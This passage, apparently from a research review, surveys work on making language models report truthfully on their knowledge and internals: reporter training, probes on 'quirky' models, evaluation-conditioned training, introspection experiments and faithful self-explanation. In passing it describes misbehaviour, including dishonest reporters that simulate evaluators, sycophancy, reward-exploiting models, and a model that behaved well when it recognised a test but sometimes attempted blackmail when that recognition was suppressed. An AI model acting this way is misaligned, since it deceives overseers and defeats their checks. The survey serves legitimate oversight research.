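To tell the two reporters apart, the developers need training examples that the engineer gets wrong and someone else gets right. More examples of the original kind would not help. A colleague could plant subtle bugs in the code and keep a list of them. Christiano and colleagues consider the same idea for the vault, where a person operates the devices, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the result. A reporter that simulates the observer would score worse on these cases. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for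 every trick the operator could have thought of, would still score perfectly. It would fail only when the AI used a trick that no human would think of.

### Whether the premises hold

Training favors some high-scoring models over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which neural networks learned simpler functions earlier. It also cites Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on the flawed labels of weaker ones and found that the strong models corrected some of the flaws. If a model already represents whether code works, reporting this may be easier to learn than predicting which bugs an engineer will overlook.

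But a bias towards simplicity can also favour dishonesty. Harris and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a simple habit of agreeing with the user that earns a lot of reward from flattered evaluators. And as the breaker's reply about atoms shows, the simpler reporter for one predictor may be the more complex one for another. Whichever way the bias runs, the strategy is still indifferent under the definition that Friedl and colleagues use if the developers don't know about the bias. To escape the theorem, developers need evidence about which way the bias runs for their own model.

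Developers could also base rewards on more than the reporter's answers. Penalties on a reporter's computation already do this, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, as developers do when they train a model on explanations derived from its internals. Such a reward need not depend on what the evaluator believes the answer to be. But someone has to establish that the method interprets the activations correctly when nobody knows the truth. Otherwise training may produce a reporter that scores well on the method without being honest, much as the human simulator scores well with the engineer.

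Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a counterpart in the model. This makes the problem look easier than it is. A code-reviewing model might instead rely on thousands of small statistical regularities, none of which corresponds to what the engineer means by a bug. It is then unclear what an honest answer to her question would be. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch and consider it a central part of the problem.

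The proofs also cover only questions about the values of variables, such as "Does this code contain a bug?" Friedl and colleagues leave questions about cause and effect, such as "Why did you approve the code?", to future work. For the answer about Saturn, we could replace the "why" question with one about a value, such as which option the model would have chosen without the hint. But the model may not have calculated that value, in which case it would have no belief to report.

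The requirement of robust capability matters most for Theorem 5.1, which applies to models that earn all the available reward. Real models do not earn all of it. If the engineer mislabelled 20 of the 1,000 training examples, an honest reporter would still earn 98% of the reward, and training might stop before it closed the remaining gap. Training would still push the model towards dishonesty in this case, but the theorem doesn't measure how strongly.

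### Which reporter training finds

The theorems do not settle how often honesty generalises, so researchers have to test it on models that give wrong answers to questions whose right answers the researchers know. In an early experiment, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned each of eight base models separately on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, which produced 96 quirky models.

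They then trained probes on the activations from Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Training a probe this way leaves the same ambiguity as training the reporter in the vault. The truth and the model's output coincide in Alice's prompts, so the probe can succeed there by tracking either, but it can't track both in Bob's prompts, where they differ.

Mallen and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Pure guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained to reproduce Bob's answers reached 0.53 on his hard questions, which serves as the floor, and probes trained on the truth in Alice's prompts reached 0.87 on hers, which serves as the ceiling. The best method for carrying a probe over from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones reached 0.79. The share of the gap that it recovered is

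(0.79 − 0.53) ÷ (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76,

or 75% before rounding. When the questions did not also become harder, the share was 89%.

So these probes mostly tracked the truth, even where the model's output was wrong. Probes on middle layers usually continued to do so, but those on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answers instead. The share of the gap recovered also varied by subject, from about 40% for science questions to 92% for questions about which hemisphere a city is in. Some of the loss came from the probes, not from missing information. When Mallen and colleagues let the probes train on the true answers in Bob's prompts, they recovered 98% of the gap.

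If the evaluator's labels are the problem, a method that doesn't use them might help. Mallen and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search, which looks for a pattern in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap on average using only Alice's easy questions. The share fell to 15% with questions from both characters and all levels of difficulty, where a method without labels ought to have an advantage.

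This is encouraging evidence for probes, but it transfers poorly to models that explain themselves in words. The probes were linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. They can't simulate an evaluator unless the target model has already computed what the evaluator would believe. A language model trained as a reporter doesn't have this limit. The quirky models were also small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters, and their fine-tuning rewarded them for using the truth whenever Alice's name appeared. A model consistently rewarded for satisfying its evaluator might represent the truth less clearly.

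Harris and colleagues try instead to change what the model learns from flawed feedback. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt includes a description of the evaluator who will judge the answer. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any the model encountered and hope the model will answer in a way that would satisfy that evaluator.

Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts written to suit four kinds of evaluator, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with a description of the evaluator accompanying each text. They then told the model that an unbiased evaluator would judge its answers, and tested it on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides. A judge model rated 64.8% of the pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without descriptions, 49.4% after training with shuffled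 descriptions, and 82.0% for the original model. The descriptions prevented about half of the drop in even-handedness caused by training on the slanted texts. Harris and colleagues call the results directional, because the judge came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the texts.

Harris and colleagues' other experiment used arithmetic, where the truth is not in dispute. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for approving one, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt included the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage that rose with s, from 33% to 100%. After training, they set the percentage to 0%, a value the model had never seen.

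With the labels, false approvals fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These averages combine six training runs in which the model learned to use the label with three in which it remained sycophantic. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than approving it, so training had already rewarded honesty under the less suggestible evaluators. The model only had to extend that pattern to a lower percentage.

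ARC had considered a similar proposal in its competition and described how it might fail. A model trained with a series of increasingly careful evaluators, each with a label, may learn to predict how each real evaluator behaves, and then respond unpredictably to a label for an evaluator who could never have existed. Harris and colleagues discuss this objection and expect models to take the description of a hypothetical evaluator at least partly at face value, but say they are uncertain. Their experiments can't settle the question, since a model of this size can easily predict the judgments of an evaluator who knows that 3 + 4 is 7. But an evaluator who notices every bug in a program that no human understands is much further from anything in the training data.

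*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains for honesty directly by giving a model an additional "honest persona", which a special string in the prompt activates. In tests on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward system, the persona detected the exploits with 96% accuracy. It also often listed the exploits when asked about itself in an otherwise empty conversation, although it had not been trained to do so. The researchers conclude that the persona draws on the model's own knowledge, since an outside observer could not have known about the invented flaws. They accept that it relies partly on shortcuts, because another model generated its training data.

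Training of this kind still needs examples of honest answers, and whoever writes them has to know the truth. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a typical method, in which a language model receives an assistant's deceptive instructions and dishonest reply, then rewrites the reply to admit to the instructions. Developers can produce as many of these confessions as they like, but only about secrets they already know.

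## Training a model to describe its own internals

Li and colleagues take their training answers from measurements, so they don't need a writer who already knows the truth. They run an interpretability procedure T on a target model M to answer a question q about its internals, then turn the result into a sentence. That sentence is the correct explanation, E = T(M, q), and they fine-tune a copy of M to make it more likely to produce E when asked q. If the measurement shows that the hint decided the model's answer, training doesn't reward an explanation about Saturn's rotation, however convincing it sounds.

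### Three tasks

In the feature-description task, the explainer describes what a direction in the target's activations represents. Li and colleagues took these directions, called features, from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database. A language model had written them from examples of text that activated each feature. The explainer receives the feature's vector inside a question about what it means and is trained to output the description.

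In the patching task, the researchers run the target on, for example, "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer is given the text, the inserted activation, and the position and layers where it was inserted, and has to predict whether the target's answer will change and, if so, to what.

In the input-removal task, the explainer reads a multiple-choice question with a hint, as in the Saturn example, and predicts what the target would answer without the hint. Rerunning the target without the hint gives the answer that the explainer should have predicted.

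### The simulator score

Feature descriptions are the hardest of the three to grade, because the labels from Neuronpedia contain mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore also test each description against the feature itself. They give the description to another language model, the simulator, which predicts how active the feature will be on each token of a passage. The simulator score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, averaged over passages and multiplied by 100.

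For example, a feature's activations on the words "flights from Tokyo to Paris" might be 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. Given the description "city names", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10. The correlation with the actual activations is 0.98, for a score of 98. Given "words about travel", it might predict 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which scores −40.

A high score means that we can tell from the description when the feature is active, but not what the model does with it.

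### Results on features and activations

Li and colleagues trained their explainers only on features, with Llama-3.1-8B as the main target. They then tested them on features held out from training, on full activations, which mix many features together, and on differences between the activations for two similar sentences. These are the simulator scores:

| Explainer | Held-out features | Full activations | Activation differences |
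|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, vectors not aligned beforehand | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, vectors aligned beforehand | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
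| Original labels | 43.3 | – | – |

The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the most similar feature in the training set and repeats its description. The target's copy beats this baseline in every column, so it has learned to do more than retrieve stored descriptions. But a score of 45 is only moderate, since a description with a correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in a feature's activity.

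The explainers differ most clearly in how their scores change from features to full activations. The copy's score does not fall, while Qwen's drops by about half and the unaligned 70-billion-parameter model's by two-thirds. On full activations, even the nearest-neighbour method beats every explainer from outside the target's immediate family. The copy's score does fall on activation differences, to 32.0.

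On full activations, training helped less than the comparison with Qwen suggests. The untrained target already scored 43.3 when asked to define the inserted vector as though it were a word, and training a copy of it raised the score by only about six points. The untrained score is inflated, however, because the researchers tried five strengths for the vector and kept the best result.

Li and colleagues also claim that self-explanation is about a hundred times more data-efficient than the nearest-neighbour method. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached between 71% and 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure. This implies scores of roughly 36 on held-out features, 44 on full activations and 26 on differences, all better than the nearest-neighbour method achieved with the full training set. On a fourth measure, in which a language model judges how closely a description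 matches its label, the copy would score about 54, below the nearest-neighbour method's 58.5. The claim is therefore fair as a rough comparison, although 0.8% is still 1,024 labelled features per layer, or about 32,000 in all.

### Results on patching and hints

For the other two tasks, Li and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen3-8B. The trained Qwen predicted the exact result of patching in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for the trained Llama. For predicting what would happen without the hint, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%.

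Without this training, Qwen got only 5.0% and 8.9% exactly right. Removing the hint changed its answer in two-thirds of cases, but it predicted a change in only 8.6%. Training can therefore get a model to predict an influence that it would otherwise deny. But the question named the hint, so the explainer did not have to discover it.

### Privileged access or resemblance

Li and colleagues attribute much of the copy's success to privileged access, meaning that a model can describe itself better than another model given the same training can. The comparison with Qwen supports this, but comparisons with more closely related models do not. Llama-3-8B is a different model from the target, Llama-3.1-8B, but it has the same architecture and similar training, and it explains the target about as well as the target's own copy does. When the target was the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-trained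 version did better than the copy. The judge gave its descriptions 57.1 and the copy's 43.5.

The best explainers represent text in a similar way to the target model. Li and colleagues measured how closely each explainer's activations matched the target's on the same text. The match in where features became active was 94% for Llama-3-8B, 89% for the instruction-trained Llama and almost zero for Qwen, and explanation quality generally followed the same order. The researchers tested this more directly with the 70-billion-parameter model by first fitting a map from the target's activations to the larger model's. Its score on full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. The larger model had been capable of better descriptions, but the unmapped vectors were in a different coordinate system from its own.

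*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) develops this objection. A model already works in its own representational space, while any other model must first learn to translate, so an advantage in describing itself follows from the architecture and requires no special process of introspection. Li and colleagues note the correlation with similarity but still describe the result as privileged access. The disagreement is partly about words, because Li and colleagues' definition includes advantages that come from shared coordinates. By that definition, closely related models also have privileged access to the model they describe.

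The patching and hint results are inconclusive because Li and colleagues compared only Qwen and Llama in these tasks, with no close relatives. For patching, they also trained a version of Qwen's copy without showing it the inserted activation. Its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, and it still beat Llama, which had the activation, so most of the copy's advantage must have come from what it could work out from the text. In the hint task, a copy can do well by answering the question as if the hint weren't there, because it tends to make the same choices as the target. This produces a useful prediction without inspecting the calculation that used the hint. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) makes the general point that accurate explanations of behaviour may not require access to activations.

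Evidence from reports about behaviour is also mixed. The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations held even for Gemma 3 models, which have no private reasoning text to draw on. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to predict each other's behaviour just as well as their own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites Song and colleagues' finding that models judge their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their outputs are) no better than they judge other models'.

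For oversight, the size of the advantage may matter more than its source. A developer who wants descriptions of a model's activations can train a copy or sibling of that model, and either should work. An outside auditor who has only an unrelated model would do much worse.

### A copy that explains the original

The explainer begins as a copy of the target, but training changes only the copy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. The trained copy describes the model it was copied from, and its descriptions may not fit its own altered calculations. The original model's explanation of why it chose Saturn will be no better than before.

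An advantage of freezing the target, though, is that training can change only the explanations. Rewarding a model for explaining itself could also change the activations being explained, perhaps making them easier to describe without making the model's behaviour any safer.

### When a student exceeds its labels

The trained explainer depends on the procedure that supplied its training answers. For features, another language model wrote those answers by summarising examples, and it made mistakes. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The summarising model labelled it as technical terms about computation, while the trained explainer correctly described it as comparisons and contrasts.

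Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of these failures to poor labels, 11% to errors by the judge, 18% to features too rarely active to characterise, and about 27% to mistakes by the explainer. These were the worst-scoring cases, so the shares don't measure how often labels are wrong overall. But the simulator scores also suggest that the labels are flawed. On held-out features, the copy scored 45.1, while the labels it had learned to imitate scored 43.3.

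A student model can be more accurate than its training labels when the errors in those labels are scattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 similar features respond to contrasts, and that the labelling model describes 80 of them correctly and gives the other 20 unrelated descriptions. If nothing in the vectors indicates which 20 are wrong, the student's best prediction for all 100 is "contrasts", which is correct even for the 20 that were mislabelled. But if the labelling model always describes a recognisable kind of contrast as technical vocabulary, the student can learn that error, as in the theorems about honest reporting.

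Comparison with the original labels can reliably show only the first kind of improvement. Li and colleagues trained the simulator partly on Neuronpedia labels, so if the labels consistently omit some aspect of the features, the simulator may miss it too. The model being trained to describe the features would then score well even if its descriptions repeated the omission.

Patching and hint removal avoid this problem because the answers come from running the target model. They have a narrower weakness, which is that each answer describes the effect of one particular intervention. In the patching experiments, for example, the researchers averaged activations over a block of eight or nine layers and inserted the average into every layer of the block, which the model would not do by itself.

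Training on any of the three tasks also requires a procedure that can already produce the right answers. Nobody has one for "What is this model trying to achieve?", so we can't train an explainer on that question this way. An explainer trained on other questions might generalise to ones like this, but we could not check its answers. Li and colleagues recommend checking these explanations against more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

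### Reporting a planted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed that Anthropic's Claude models can sometimes report on their activations without special training. He recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust", subtracted its average activations for other words, and used the difference as a vector for dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, asked whether it detected anything, and added the vector as it replied.

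Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have worked out the state by reading its own output. It must also register that it is in the state, because a vector for "love" could make it say "love" without its registering anything. Lindsey tries to test this last condition by asking the model whether it notices anything unusual, but regards the evidence as indirect.

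A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In one case, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model, including Opus 4.1, claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. So a correct report from this model is good evidence of an injection, but a denial is very weak evidence that there was none.

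The results also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 out of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. An overseer searching for latent information usually cannot give the model this guidance, because doing so requires some idea of what might be there.

Another experiment shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. But if he had injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it.

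Later experiments replicated the basic effect in open-weight models, including a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (*Latent Introspection*, 2026). *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found evidence of detection beyond what its controls could explain, but the results were very sensitive to the prompt. The models could often detect that something had happened without identifying what it was, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection and identification to different circuits in different layers. A model may therefore correctly detect an anomaly but make up its content.

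If detection works by noticing anomalies, it is poorly suited to finding ordinary latent information. A vector for dust is out of place in a conversation about something else, but a model that has read and followed a hint may contain nothing unusual.

### Representations that can reach words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for the part of an activation that a model can report. The researchers, at Anthropic, use a method called the Jacobian lens. They make a tiny change to an activation at one layer, calculate how it alters the final-layer activations at that position and later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix per layer:

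J = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in activation at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into token scores, as the model usually does, produces a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later. Each word has its own direction in activation space. Because only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, the researchers define the "J-space" as the set of activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions.

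In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the Soccer direction for the Rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". They then took concept vectors like those Lindsey had used and split each into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of a vector's variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's small effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

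A model represents more than it can report. In the layers where the J-space is active, it never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in activations. Much of the remainder concerns grammar and other routine processing, so it doesn't follow that nine-tenths of the important information is hidden. But the remainder can include information that affects the output. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model reported one. Information outside the J-space may therefore become reportable if someone asks the right question.

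The model's answer may still not describe what drives its behaviour. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the same research, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. An overseer who relied on the model's answer would wrongly expect it to continue in French, even though the answer accurately reflected the J-space.

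The lens has also revealed relevant information that the model did not volunteer. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a staged scenario with an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model did not attempt blackmail, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the directions associated with being tested. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

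But the Jacobian lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it lists words without showing how they relate. If "hint" appeared in the lens before the Saturn answer, we would know that the concept was available to the model, but not whether the hint determined the answer.

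## Training a model to state what influenced its answers

Several research groups have used the counterfactual test to train models. They change one thing in a model's input, check whether the answer changes, and train the model to name that thing if it made a difference. Li and colleagues trained a copy of a model to describe the frozen original, whereas these groups want a model that can explain its own current behaviour.

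Like Li and colleagues' measurements, this signal doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation, but it covers only the factors that somebody thought to change.

### A correct explanation can become false

Suppose a model answers "Saturn" when given a hint and "Jupiter" without it. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to "Jupiter", and we record this as a training label. Training on thousands of such labels adjusts the same weights that produce the model's answers, so the model may start to ignore the hint and answer "Jupiter" both times. The label is then false, and a model that repeats it is describing how it behaved before training. Because each label describes a particular model's behavior, a label that is correct for one model may also be wrong for another.

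Researchers can deal with this by repeating the test throughout training, which means running the model again on both versions of every question. Alternatively, they can try to keep its behaviour from changing. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, did this with Qwen3-8B by minimising

error on the explanation labels + λ × change in the model's answers,

where λ sets how strongly training holds the answers to those of the original model. The labels described the original model and stayed the same throughout.

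The model's behaviour still changed a little, so Guo and colleagues could check whether its explanations matched the old behaviour or the new. They used multiple-choice questions with hints, moral judgments about people's stories, and requests that the model might refuse depending on the user's stated role. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for the hinted questions, 82% for the moral judgments and 63% for the requests, although no label had described the new behaviour.

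When Guo and colleagues set λ to zero, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations described the original model more accurately than the current one. Fixed labels can therefore work if the model continues to behave much as the labels say. But similar behaviour may not be enough, since they also found some evidence against this account when they varied the learning rate.

They also patched activations to see whether the model's answers and explanations relied on the same internal calculations. Patches that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This result is better evidence of faithfulness than a high score alone. But each question specified which part of the input to consider, so the model never had to find the influence itself.

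### Naming the most important word

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025), the model does have to find the influence, but only a single word. The researchers measured how much each word in a text contributed to the model's answer:

influence of a word = p(answer, full text) − p(answer, text with that word blanked out)

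Doi and colleagues taught two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, to identify the word that most influenced their answer. The training label is the word that reduces the model's confidence most when blanked out. If a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative, for example, that word is probably "hate". The models learned to give this explanation in three styles. They name the word in the attribution style, rewrite the text with the word blanked out in the redaction style, and replace the word with one that should reverse the answer in the counterfactual style. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of social media posts, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and sort news by topic.

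They trained on these labels directly, without a reward, and then tested each explanation by making the edit it implied and checking whether the answer changed. For the 13B model on sentiment, the share of explanations that passed rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for attribution, from 11.0% to 20.4% for redaction, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for counterfactuals. Across both models, scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of task and style and fell in three. Training the models only on the correct answers to the tasks had little effect on their explanations or made them worse.

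The 25.5% pass rate is close to that of the labels themselves, which passed only about 30% of the time for this model and style. Often no single word decides the answer, so many explanations fail the test even though they correctly name the most important one.

Some of the improvement carried over to new conditions. After attribution training on sentiment, the 13B model's pass rate rose by 7.2 percentage points on the sentence task and 4.4 on news topics. Models trained in the redaction and counterfactual styles struggled with new tasks. Only attribution training kept its benefit consistently when the models could name several words. Training in one style often helped in the others, so the models had learned more than a particular format.

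### Rewarding the right mentions

Users usually want an explanation in sentences. Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on such explanations by reinforcement learning. They inserted either a random word that fitted the grammar or an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". The model answered with and without the insertion, then explained the answer it gave with it. The reward was

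1 if the insertion changed the answer and the explanation mentions it,
1 if the insertion did not change the answer and the explanation omits it,
0 otherwise.

The insertion changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would score 0.5 on average. The table shows how strongly the insertion's influence on the answer correlated with whether the model mentioned it. The training tasks concerned social situations and whether one sentence follows from another, while the new tasks concerned common sense and multi-step factual questions.

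| Model and insertion | Trained tasks, before | Trained tasks, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Training clearly helped on familiar tasks. The abstract highlights Qwen's 0.69 on new tasks, but this is the best of four results, and both results for random words are close to zero.

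Cheah and colleagues also trained separate versions of the models to answer only yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Qwen's predictions correlated with the truth at 0.55 for random words and about 0.6 for opinions. Yet when these versions had to explain their answers, they usually did not mention the influence, and often wrote that the word had not affected their decision. A model can evidently learn to detect an influence when asked about it without learning to mention it when explaining its answers.

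The reward depends only on whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, not on what the explanation says about it. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and inserting the word "tutorially" into an option makes Llama switch from that option to "make sure the directions were accurate". The trained model's explanation is that Remy would be brief "without worrying about" whether the directions were accurate or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This earns full reward for using the word, although it doesn't say that the word mattered and it contradicts the model's own answer. In another example, Qwen's explanation was that "smilingly" added a detail the original sentence didn't support, which is a reasonable account of why the word changed its answer.

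Cheah and colleagues also checked whether the trained models gamed the reward by copying more of the question into their explanations or by writing shorter ones. The models did not copy more, but their explanations were shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. A shorter explanation is less likely to include an unwanted mention, but it also gives an overseer less to read.

The labels may also be out of date. Cheah and colleagues measured each insertion's influence once, on the original model, and did not measure how much training changed the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that some of the gain might come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the original model's decisions or the trained model's. Until someone repeats the experiment with fresh labels at every step, the scores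 are uncertain evidence that the trained models describe their current behaviour.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other researchers test a model's knowledge of itself by asking it to predict its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models a prompt and asked them to predict a property of the answer they would give, such as its second letter or whether it would favour wealth. Each model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the model on the prompt to check whether the prediction was right.

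GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on examples of that behaviour. To test whether other models could predict GPT-4o as well, Binder and colleagues trained them on the same examples. Llama 70B predicted GPT-4o correctly only 36.6% of the time. When the model being predicted was Llama 70B, its own accuracy was 48.5% and GPT-4o's was 31.8%. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable.

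The models also learned how likely they were to give other answers, although their training examples included only their most likely one. For example, if a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a well-calibrated prediction gives a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average calibration error from 23.0 to 8.7, while a different model trained on the same examples had an error of 21.3.

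In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself in the training data. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions of what it would do matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Like the results of Guo and colleagues, this suggests that a model's statements about itself can change with its behaviour without new labels for those statements.

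Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates its answer internally and then uses it to work out the requested property. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. It would also limit the value of these predictions for oversight, because anyone can get the same information by running the model, and the answer may not reveal what caused it.

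Their least favourable result concerns the kind of influence that matters most here. Llama 70B was trained to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers, and it was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5% accuracy, so Llama's predictions were useful but provided nothing that an outsider couldn't have supplied.

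### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about the causes of their choices. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options with five attributes. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. A random weight between −100 and 100 determined how much he cared about each attribute, and he chose the option with the higher total:

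score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a character choosing between condos gives ceiling height a weight of 80, floor space −40, and everything else 0. A condo rated 0.9 for height and 0.5 for space scores 52, so he prefers it to one rated 0.4 for height and 0.1 for space, which scores 28. The training data contained 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

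After training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on these choices, Plunkett and colleagues used 5,000 new choices to estimate how heavily each model actually weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked each model what weights it was using. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original versions of the models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not explain the result.

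Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which means the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in the actual weights, up from 25–30%. They note that the best result for people on similar tasks is a correlation of about 0.80.

This training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not planted. For new characters and new kinds of choice, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is some of the best evidence that explanation training generalises, because most of the influences an overseer cares about are not planted. But the control based on common sense does not work here, because a model's ordinary view of which cereal a character would prefer is probably close to what many people and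 other models would guess. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether another model could report the weights equally well.

They also don't claim that the models look inward. Learning to make certain choices may have taught the models to describe those choices, much as a person who learns a rule by example may also learn to state it. In a simple case, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to particular prompts with arbitrary words. The model could then say what its first word would be, although it hadn't been trained on such questions. It seems to have associated each word with its prompt and given that word whether it was asked to reply to the prompt or to predict its reply. Such a report can be accurate, but it may stop being so if later training changes the behaviour and leaves the association in place.

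### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

As with descriptions of activations, a model's advantage over outsiders may come only from resemblance. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open-weight models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They measured the probability each model assigned to two sentences, one grammatical and one not, and separately asked it which was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict a near-identical model's.

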